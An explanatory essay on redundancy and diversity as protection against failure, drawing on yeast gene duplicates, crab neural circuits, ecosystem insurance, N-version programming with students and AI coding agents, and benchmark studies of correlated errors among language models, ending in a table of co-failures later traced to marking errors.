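Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and since 2002 laboratories have been able to order a set of strains that each lack one of them. About 80% of the deletions have no obvious effect when the yeast grows in a nutrient-rich laboratory broth.

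A cell might cope with the deletion of a gene because it has a second, similar copy, or because a different set of genes can do the same work. In *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues (2003) compared the growth of yeast strains that had lost a duplicated gene with that of strains that had lost a gene without a duplicate. The yeast was significantly more likely to cope with the loss of a duplicated gene, and more likely still if the two copies had similar sequences. They estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the gene deletions that have no visible effect.

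A weakness of this comparison is that evolution may have duplicated mainly genes that mattered little in the first place, which would make the duplicates look protective even if they weren't. *Backup without redundancy* (Ihmels, Collins and colleagues, 2007) avoided this problem by using data on strains that lack two genes at once. If one copy covers for the other, deleting both should do much more harm than expected from the two single deletions.

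The data included 90 genes with exactly one duplicate, and 59 of these had little or no effect when deleted alone. Among genes without a duplicate, 47% had little or no effect when deleted. At that rate, we would expect about 42 of the 90 to be dispensable, which is 17 fewer than observed. Deleting the duplicate as well had a severe effect for the same number, 17 of the 59. Duplicates therefore do protect against gene loss, but they account for only 29% of the 59 dispensable genes. The data covered two areas of cell biology, and other genes may behave differently.

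Degeneracy may not explain all the remaining cases. Some of those genes have a backup of a different kind, but others may not have been needed in rich medium. Whitacre lists degeneracy's total contribution to biological robustness as unknown.

The 17 backups were also less dependable than they looked. When Ihmels and colleagues examined growth under 51 drugs and other stresses, deleting a gene with a working backup did slightly more harm on average than deleting other genes. Most of the copies had diverged and shared only some of their functions. The exceptions included genes for histones, the proteins that DNA is wound around. Two of these genes encode identical proteins, but the cell needs so much of the protein that it normally uses both. Either copy is enough in rich medium, but losing one does harm in many other conditions.

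A second copy can even add a way to fail. The Scientist's *Duplicated Genes May Reduce Resilience in Yeast* reports that some duplicated proteins depend on each other, so losing one disables both. *PARPAL*, which describes a database of yeast duplicates, reports that this often happens when the two proteins bind to each other.

### Backups that look idle

Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, asked what the apparently dispensable genes are for. They ran 1,144 assays, growing the deletion strains with various chemicals or under environmental stress. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

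Their result doesn't contradict that of Gu and colleagues, because a duplicate can compensate for a missing gene in rich medium yet fail to when a drug is present. Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues (2010) later analyzed the same data in *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast* and found that deleting either member of a duplicated pair tended to slow growth under similar conditions. A full backup would have prevented any slowing, so they concluded that such genes are only partly redundant.

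Yeast can absorb tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins, from food or make its own. Having these two quite different processes protects the cell, though the backup can go unnoticed. In a broth full of tryptophan, the genes for making it seem useless, but strains that can't make it grow poorly in the cold or under high pressure, both of which reduce absorption. In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) found that these strains were also sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, many of which probably interfere with the supply of tryptophan.

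Turco and colleagues combined 14,495 screens from 531 publications. Virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen, but the median gene had one in only 0.6% of them. They counted a score as strong if it lay more than three standard deviations from that of the typical strain. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 0.3% would pass that threshold by chance, so with this many screens a gene could easily pass it at least once without having a real effect. A tenth of the genes passed it less than 0.3% of the time. The screens are therefore better evidence that strong effects are rare than that no gene is dispensable.

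A short test can easily miss the value of a part that is needed so rarely. Suppose our hospital's clerks are needed on 0.6% of working days, or about three days every two years. A 100-day trial then has a 55% chance of including no such day (0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55), and managers might conclude that they could do without the clerks. A better trial would create the conditions in which the clerks should matter, for example by switching the model off or feeding it letters about rare diseases.

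Testing in more cell lines also reveals more backup among human genes. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, disabled both members of 678 pairs of duplicated genes in two types of human cell. They found signs of backup in 42 pairs, but only 12 showed it in both cell types. After adding data from four other studies, they found backup in 2% to 5% of pairs in any one cell line, and in 10% to 14% of pairs in at least one of ten lines.

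Some of that increase may be error, since each extra cell line adds another chance of a false positive. In large surveys of randomly chosen human gene pairs, about 1.7% showed the same sign of backup. Only 99 of 2,168 pairs in one combined data set, and 120 of 4,859 in another, showed backup across a large share of the cell lines. Shen and colleagues infer from indirect evidence, such as which genes are active together before birth, that these pairs also protect people. Gene copies that back each other up broadly therefore seem to be a small minority in human cells, although many more pairs may do so occasionally.

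### One rhythm from many circuits

In crabs, a small group of neurons drives part of the stomach. These neurons fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm, and the muscles work properly only if the order and relative timing are right. Neuroscientists once commonly assumed that an animal had to keep the properties of each neuron and connection close to particular values to produce such a rhythm.

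In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) tested this assumption by simulating more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, each with its own combination of connection strengths and neuron properties. Widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from another model. Among simulated circuits with the same firing order and similar timing, seven of the 15 adjustable values varied across more than 94% of their allowed ranges.

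A simulation can show that different circuits could produce the same rhythm, but not that real crabs have such different circuits. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to determine how animals are built.

Heating real circuits provides a partial test. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the neurons that set the pace of the rhythm in the crab *Cancer borealis* and warmed them from 7°C to 31°C. In the sea, this crab experiences temperatures of 8–24°C. At moderate temperatures, the isolated neurons sped up as they warmed but stayed active for a constant share of each cycle, as the intact circuit does. Above 23°C, the rhythm sped up in some preparations, slowed in others and stopped in many.

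*Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* reports a similar result in another crab, *Carcinus maenas*. At 35°C the rhythm broke down in ways that varied widely between animals, from irregular bursts to several types of neuron falling silent. The rhythm resumed when the researchers cooled the circuit.

Hidden differences between the circuits are a likely explanation, but the heating experiments didn't measure every property of every neuron, and some preparations may have been in poorer condition. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* suggests that differences in the neurons' own electrical properties would matter most. In 100 simulated circuits with different settings and similar output, the rhythm withstood changes to the connections better than changes to those properties.

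These experiments show that parts can look like copies until conditions change. Similarly, if two language models agree on every routine letter, the hospital can't tell from those letters, however many there are, whether the models will agree on an unusual one. The experiments don't show one circuit taking over from another, since a crab whose rhythm stops has no spare. Any protection is for the population, because a heatwave that stops the rhythm in some crabs may leave it running in others.

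### Response diversity and the insurance hypothesis

Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003), in *Response Diversity, Ecosystem Change, and Resilience*, define response diversity as the variety of reactions to environmental change among species that contribute to the same function. Ten bee species that all stop flying in cold weather have no response diversity to cold, even if each pollinates an orchard well in warm weather.

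The coral reefs of Jamaica lost their response diversity before anyone noticed its value, because fishing had removed most of the fish that eat seaweed. Vast numbers of a sea urchin, *Diadema*, still ate the seaweed, but in 1983 a disease killed nearly all of them. Hughes (1994), in *Catastrophes, Phase Shifts, and Large-Scale Degradation of a Caribbean Coral Reef*, reports that seaweed cover on the reefs rose from 4% to 92%. The disease wasn't the only cause, since a hurricane had already broken much of the coral. But having millions of urchins didn't protect the reefs from a disease that killed urchins, whereas fish might have survived it and kept eating the seaweed.

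Yachi and Loreau (1999) expressed the argument mathematically in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*. Their insurance hypothesis is that when conditions fluctuate, having more species makes an ecosystem's output steadier and can raise its average. Both effects depend on the species responding differently to the changes.

A simple calculation shows the steadying effect. Suppose n species contribute equally, the yield of each varies from year to year with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ. The standard deviation of their average yield is

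σ × √(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

Sixteen species reduce the variation to 25% of σ if they vary independently (ρ = 0), but only to 59% if ρ is 0.3. At that correlation, no number of species can reduce it below 55%. The shared part of the variation sets this limit, as the beta factor does for copies.

The average yield rises if whichever species does best in a given year can take over the space. Suppose each species' yield is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. One species then averages 50, the best of two averages 67, and the best of four averages 80.

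### The grassland plots at Cedar Creek

At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, ecologists sowed 168 plots with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species of grassland plants, drawn at random from a pool of 18, then weeded and measured them every year. Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) report the first decade in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*, defining stability as a plot's mean annual growth divided by its standard deviation over the years. Plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one, even though the individual species in them fluctuated more.

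They attributed the extra stability to averaging over many species and to the higher mean growth of diverse plots. They found no evidence that the plants' yields were less correlated in more diverse plots. The protection therefore came from having different species, but it depended more on averaging their yields than on one species taking over when another failed.

The higher growth had already caused a dispute. Tilman, Reich and colleagues had reported in 2001 that after seven years, 16-species plots held 2.7 times as much plant mass as single-species plots. Huston (1997), in *Hidden Treatments in Ecological Experiments*, had warned that such comparisons can mislead, because a plot with more species is more likely to contain a very productive one. If species are drawn at random from a pool of 18, a 16-species plot has an 89% chance of containing the most productive species, and a single-species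 plot has a 6% chance. If that species then takes over, its presence explains the higher growth, rather than the number of species.

Loreau and Hector (2001), in *Partitioning selection and complementarity in biodiversity experiments*, showed how to separate the two explanations by comparing each species' yield in a mixture with its yield when grown alone. In this invented example, the figures are grams per square metre:

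| | Grown alone | Mixture in which B takes over | Mixture in which both do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 200 | 0 | 133 |
| Species B | 400 | 400 | 267 |
| Total | | 400 | 400 |

If each species yielded as much per unit area on its half of the plot as it does alone, a mixture would yield 300. Both mixtures yield 100 more than this. In one, the whole gain comes from the more productive species dominating the plot (selection). In the other, each species produces two-thirds of its usual yield on half the space, so the gain comes from growing together (complementarity). The two mixtures have the same total yield, but if a disease kills B, only the one that keeps both species still has plenty of A.

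Loreau and Hector applied the method to a grassland experiment at several European sites. Selection varied from negative to positive and averaged about zero, while complementarity was positive overall. At Cedar Creek, many of the diverse plots outgrew the best single-species plot, which selection alone can't explain. The critics still have a point, because complementarity may depend on a few species with special abilities, such as legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil and so feed their neighbours. Average growth probably depends less on the number of species than on having the right combination, but averaging over fluctuations depends on having several species that grow.

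### Rice and salmon

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2000) describes the largest of these field trials, which took place on working farms in Yunnan, China. Farmers there grew a valuable sticky rice that was very susceptible to blast, a fungal disease. They planted rows of it between rows of resistant hybrid rice in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, leaving some plots with a single variety for comparison. Blast on the sticky rice was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in the single-variety plots, and the sticky rice yielded 89% more.

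The resistant plants protected the susceptible ones by standing between them, so fewer spores reached a plant they could infect. They didn't take over from plants that had failed. This kind of diversity prevents a failure from spreading, and the uniform American maize crop lacked it in the epidemic of 1970. It can't help a hospital whose two models independently misread the same letter, but it could slow a malicious program that passes from one system to the next.

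The trial had no separate townships without mixtures, so it can't isolate the effect of planting mixtures over a whole region. Because spores cross field boundaries, the comparison plots may have had less blast than they would have had if surrounded by susceptible rice. If so, the benefit of mixtures is larger than the trial measured.

The sockeye salmon of Alaska's Bristol Bay are a single species, but they belong to several hundred populations that spawn in different streams, rivers and lakes and spend different numbers of years at sea. In *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (2010), Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues used five decades of records to calculate that the number of returning fish would have varied 2.2 times as much from year to year if all the salmon had formed one uniform population. The fishery would then have had to close ten times as often.

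These salmon are nearly copies of one another by the usual definition of redundancy, since any of them can supply the catch. They protect the fishery because they live in different places and on different schedules, so a dry summer that ruins one stream may suit another. Running identical copies of a program in separate data centres gives the same kind of protection against a local power cut.

The 2.2-fold reduction in variability is relative to a calculated catch from uniform salmon, because the fifty years of fishing cannot be repeated with a uniform population. If variability means the standard deviation divided by the mean, n equal and independent populations reduce it by a factor of √n, so a 2.2-fold reduction corresponds to about five such populations. Several hundred populations therefore steadied the catch only as much as five equal, independent ones would have, partly because some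 are much larger than others and partly because they all feed in the same ocean.

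## Experiments with independently written programs

A backup against programming errors has to be a different program, because a copy has the same errors. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write programs separately from one specification. The system runs all the programs on the same inputs and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Researchers can run such programs on the same million inputs and count every time two or more fail together, which ecologists can't do with species in a grassland.

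### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities about 3,000 miles apart each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program received up to 100 points from a radar, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single set used for all the programs could have filtered out mistakes they shared.

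Knight and Leveson ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times.

Let pᵢ be the probability that program i fails on an input. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails is the product of all the terms (1−pᵢ). The probability that two or more fail together is one minus this product, minus the probability that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the expected number of joint failures as 127 in the million inputs. The programs actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

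Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from California on 936. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but both failed on 325.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and many of these came from gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers.

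Knight and Leveson concluded only that the programs didn't fail independently on this problem. Voting still reduced failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that the average program failed on about 698 inputs per million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 37 on average, a 19-fold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the reduction would have been about 650-fold. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

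### The dispute over the method

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment hadn't tested N-version programming properly. They considered the students' work casual, the six-page specification too small and the testing inadequate. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes a stricter process, with explicit requirements for diversity and rules to keep the teams isolated. In an experiment by his group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), six teams wrote flight-control software in six programming languages. The 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

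Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults in the UCLA programs, including another identical pair, which suggests that shared mistakes may be harder to catch in testing than others. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

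The best evidence on this objection comes from NASA's experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the failures again weren't independent. This seems to settle the question of independence in their favour, since a more disciplined process didn't produce it either. The benefit of voting varied widely, however. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that majority voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the simulated state of the sensors.

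The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that the vote gives a wrong result only if most programs make the same error, because if they make different errors there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when it should has failed too. Who is right depends on whether stopping is safe. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. A hospital can send a letter to a clerk if its models give different answers, but a system that has to keep an aircraft stable can't stop.

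Experiments can't establish whether independently written programs fail independently in the most critical systems. American aviation rules call for no more than about one critical failure in a billion flight hours, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level of reliability. A million tests of such a system would probably produce no failures.

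### The same problem for AI coding agents

For decades, the cost of writing several programs confined the method to specialised uses. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on request, have made extra versions cheap. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to five such agents. They tried 23 combinations of agent and model, each in the programming languages Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations. Twelve didn't produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests, which left 48 configurations.

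Of the 48 programs, 27 handled all one million inputs correctly, while the worst failed on 10,469. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Much of that expected number comes from the worst program, which would often fail alongside others by chance. The excess is far larger among the 13 Pascal programs, where two or more failed together on 419 inputs and fewer than three such inputs were expected.

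In the main shared error, many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle whose angles are all under 90 degrees, but they differ if one angle is over 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this error would therefore wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

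The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those programs failed on no others. Eight of the 18 were in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python. The Rust programs failed only on the two conditions that involve this circle, so the error probably explains the failures on all 419 inputs. The error was easy to miss in testing, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

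Changing the programming language didn't remove the error because a programmer can write the wrong formula in any language. Changing the agent or model didn't reliably remove it either. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) recalls Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in similar ways make similar mistakes, and suggests that language models may have the same weakness.

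The one exception was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose 11 admitted programs did not fail on any input. A majority vote of any three Codex programs would never have failed, whereas about a third of all possible sets of three failed on at least one input. But the acceptance tests could not have revealed this, and 11 programs for one problem are too few to show that Codex would do as well on another.

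### What a majority vote removes

Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible sets of three programs, with a majority vote in each. The table gives their results and splits the mean into failures on the 419 shared inputs and on all others.

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Mean on the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| Mean on all other inputs | 230 | less than 1 |
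| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Voting removed almost every individual error, including the 10,050 failures that the worst program had outside the shared set, but only about a sixth of the shared failures. In 31% of the sets of three, two programs contain the circle error and outvote the one that is right. If the programs had failed independently, the mean failure rate after voting would have been about 0.3 per million.

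Adding versions makes a wrong majority less likely, but only slowly. In about 27% of random sets of five, most of the programs would still have the circle error. That share would approach zero in much larger sets, because fewer than half of all the programs contain the error. If more than half did, adding versions would make a wrong majority more likely, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

The same three programs protect much better if any disagreement raises an alarm. The circle error then escapes notice only if all three programs contain it, which happens in fewer than 5% of the sets. An average set would raise an alarm on about one input in 1,000. At that rate, a clerk in a hospital with 400 letters a day would have to read one extra letter every two or three days. Language models that read letters would disagree far more often than these programs, so clerks would have more letters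 to read. But a clerk who reads the letter can correct an error that a vote would have confirmed.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

The agents' results all come from one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). Twelve language models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts per combination. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

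They counted a program as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a majority of three and 0.91 for a majority of five. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with their overall counts, in which about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, so the two figures may cover different tests or use different averages.)

To measure how much shared failures limited the benefit of voting, they divided the actual gain in reliability by the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. With five programs, the ratio was 0.44. The actual gain was about 0.03, so independent failures would have given a gain of about 0.07, raising reliability to roughly 0.95.

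Using more than one model mattered most. Voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain when all five programs came from one model, compared with 44% when they came from at least two. Using a single programming language reduced the figure to 37%, and using a single style of instruction reduced it to 42%. Asking one model for an unconventional solution is therefore a poor substitute for asking another model.

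Nogueira and colleagues also scored each pair of programs by how many standard deviations its number of shared failures was above the number expected by chance. For example, two programs that each fail five of 20 tests would share 1.25 failures on average by chance, so sharing three would give a score of about 2. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases.

Part of that increase comes from having about twice as many edge cases, since the score rises with the number of tests even if the programs are no more alike. Converting the scores to correlations gives a smaller increase, from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. The programs still failed together more on edge cases, which is where a backup would be most useful.

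Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues manually inspected about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, which depended on how values were arranged in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring the arrangement. A vote can benefit from these different patterns because the programs don't all fail on the same tests, but a buyer would be wrong to take them as evidence of different reasoning.

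### Several programs or one good one

Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with coding agents useful, while Nogueira and colleagues describe its gains as modest. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that diversity helped in both studies but that neither found anything close to independence. It adds that both studies are preprints awaiting peer review.

The conclusions differ mainly because the studies compare the vote with different things. Ron and colleagues compare it with the average program, and one very bad program is included in that average. Nogueira and colleagues also compare it with the best single model. Their most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, but the better of the two reached 0.98 alone. No vote could improve on the 27 programs that never failed in Ron and colleagues' experiment either, so voting mainly protects a buyer who can't tell in advance which program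 is best.

The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary programs could be a better investment than one excellent program, even if their failures are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues found no general rule for how the benefit of voting changes with the reliability of the programs. When they removed the worst programs from the 1986 data, the benefit fell at first and then generally rose. In NASA's data, the benefit tended to be smaller when the programs were more reliable. A hospital that can afford either three programs or more thorough testing of one would have to measure how well each option works on its own task.

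Neither study from 2026 shows how the method would work in a large service. Ron and colleagues generated only one program per configuration, so another attempt could give different counts. Their specification has been public for forty years and may have been in the models' training data. Nogueira and colleagues used none of the largest models, and excluded problems that had proved very easy or very hard for earlier programs. They argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because real specifications are more ambiguous. That is plausible, but larger programs also leave more room for different designs, so the correlation could be higher or lower.

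The tested programs also took one input, gave an answer and finished. A booking system, by contrast, keeps records, so an error on Monday can change its answers on Friday. Two programs with different errors could then both be wrong by Friday, even if they first failed on different inputs. Neither study tested faults such as a network outage, which could stop every version at once.

Agents can now attempt much larger tasks. Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, points to a project with five implementations of a 23,000-line specification, and argues that the problem is now getting the specification right rather than the code. If a letter reports sudden loss of vision but the hospital's list of warning signs leaves that symptom out, every program written from the list will mark the letter as routine, and neither voting nor comparing the programs' outputs will reveal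 the mistake.

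## Benchmark tests of whether language models make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on whether different language models give the same wrong answers comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with an answer key. Public leaderboards collect hundreds of models' answers to the same questions, so researchers can easily compare the errors.

### Agreement beyond chance

The overall rate at which two models agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes, because accurate models often agree by both being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models got wrong, and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer.

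Two models can give the same wrong answer by chance. If a question has four options and each model picks at random from the three wrong ones, they agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, most questions have ten options and chance agreement is 12.7%, but pairs of the 349 models there agreed 42.3% of the time on average when both were wrong.

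To compare the two results, we can divide the agreement above chance by the largest amount possible:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives 0.40 for HELM and 0.34 for Hugging Face, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that two models always share their wrong answers.

The calculation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose models that get a question wrong choose the three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models that choose independently then match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time. Tempting wrong answers could therefore explain much of the 60%. The reason for a match matters little to a hospital that compares two models' answers to catch mistakes, because it will miss a matching mistake either way.

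### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and its last row adds up the effects of both models' accuracy.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
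| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, agreement on errors rises about six times as much when two models are both accurate as when they come from the same company. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Accurate models again deviated from the human ratings in more similar ways, but sharing a company had no effect distinguishable from zero.

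Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A hospital that bought both would in effect have two copies of one model. The features in the analysis explain only 34% to 61% of the variation between pairs, so a buyer still has to test the pair it is considering.

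### When one model marks another

Developers often use one model to judge the answers of others, and shared errors distort the scores. Suppose the judge would get 80 of 100 questions right, the model under test gets 70 right, and both are wrong on 15. Both are right on 65. The judge accepts those answers, plus any wrong answers that match its own. If the two models give the same wrong answer on a third of the 15, as expected by chance, the tested model scores 65 + 5 = 70, which happens to be its true score. If they give the same wrong answer on 60%, it scores 74.

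Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially models from the judge's company. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with a measure called CAPA. Like Kim and colleagues' measure, CAPA allows for accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. A count of final answers would miss a shared weakness if two models each gave 55% to the right answer and 45% to the same wrong one. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, Goel's group found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A hospital that asks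 one model to check another's sorting should therefore have a doctor check a sample as well.

### Similar answers to open questions

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. On a scale where identical answers score 1, answers from different models had an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

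These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request usually are. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a better comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers from the original study's data that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

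Some excess similarity remained. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 with a setting meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that the river was common, finding it in 90% of the original answers they examined. But the river is an old and common human metaphor, and neither group measured how much people's answers would vary. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that there isn't one.

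These results are only indirect evidence about backups, because similar metaphors aren't mistakes. They would matter if a hospital asked several models what might explain a patient's odd symptoms and every model listed the same few diseases. Different instructions might help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in more inventive ways, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

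### The ceiling on combining models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked beyond pairs of models and studied the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that returns one member's answer, such as a majority vote, a router (which sends each question to one model) or a cascade (which asks a more expensive model only when a cheaper model's answer seems uncertain).

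Let c be the co-failure rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. A method that returns one member's answer fails on all of these questions, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − c. A perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever any member gives one, has an accuracy of exactly 1 − c.

If the best single model is right 90% of the time and c, the share of cases that every model gets wrong, is 4%, choosing among the models' answers can add at most six percentage points. This limit doesn't apply to a clerk who rereads the letter, or to a program that builds a new answer from parts of several others.

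Chen also shows that correlations between pairs can't reveal the co-failure rate of three or more models. Suppose three models sort 1,000 letters as urgent or not urgent. Each is wrong on 20 letters, and each pair is wrong together on 10. Both columns in this table fit that description:

| | Models fail in pairs | Models fail alone or all together |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that all three get wrong | 0 | 10 |
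| Letters that exactly two get wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Letters that exactly one gets wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Ceiling on accuracy | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 97% | 99% |

Each model alone is right on 98% of letters. When the models fail in pairs, some model always has the right answer, yet the vote is less accurate than a single model. A high ceiling, meaning the accuracy reached by always picking a correct model, therefore helps only if one can tell which model to trust.

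Choosing the best model for each question is difficult in practice. For a group of 15 models, Chen calculated that a perfect selector would be right on 96.7% of questions, compared with 92.3% for the best single model. A router trained to predict the best model for each question achieved only 9% of that gain, and this could have been chance. When Chen asked a language model to do the routing, it chose the same model every time.

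### A common-mode failure that was a marking error

In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed on 17 of 330 questions (5.2%) from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2.1%, so the excess looked like a common-mode failure, in which all the models fail together.

Chen's correction, published in September as *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), traced every one of the 17 cases to an evaluation error. Sixteen were marking defects. The answer key contained entries such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", which the marking program could not match to any model's answer. The remaining case was an answer that had been cut short. Other apparent co-failures also disappeared:

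| Benchmark | Missed by every model, June | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| Harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | 0 |
| Competition programming | 5 of 63 | 0 |
| Science questions without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

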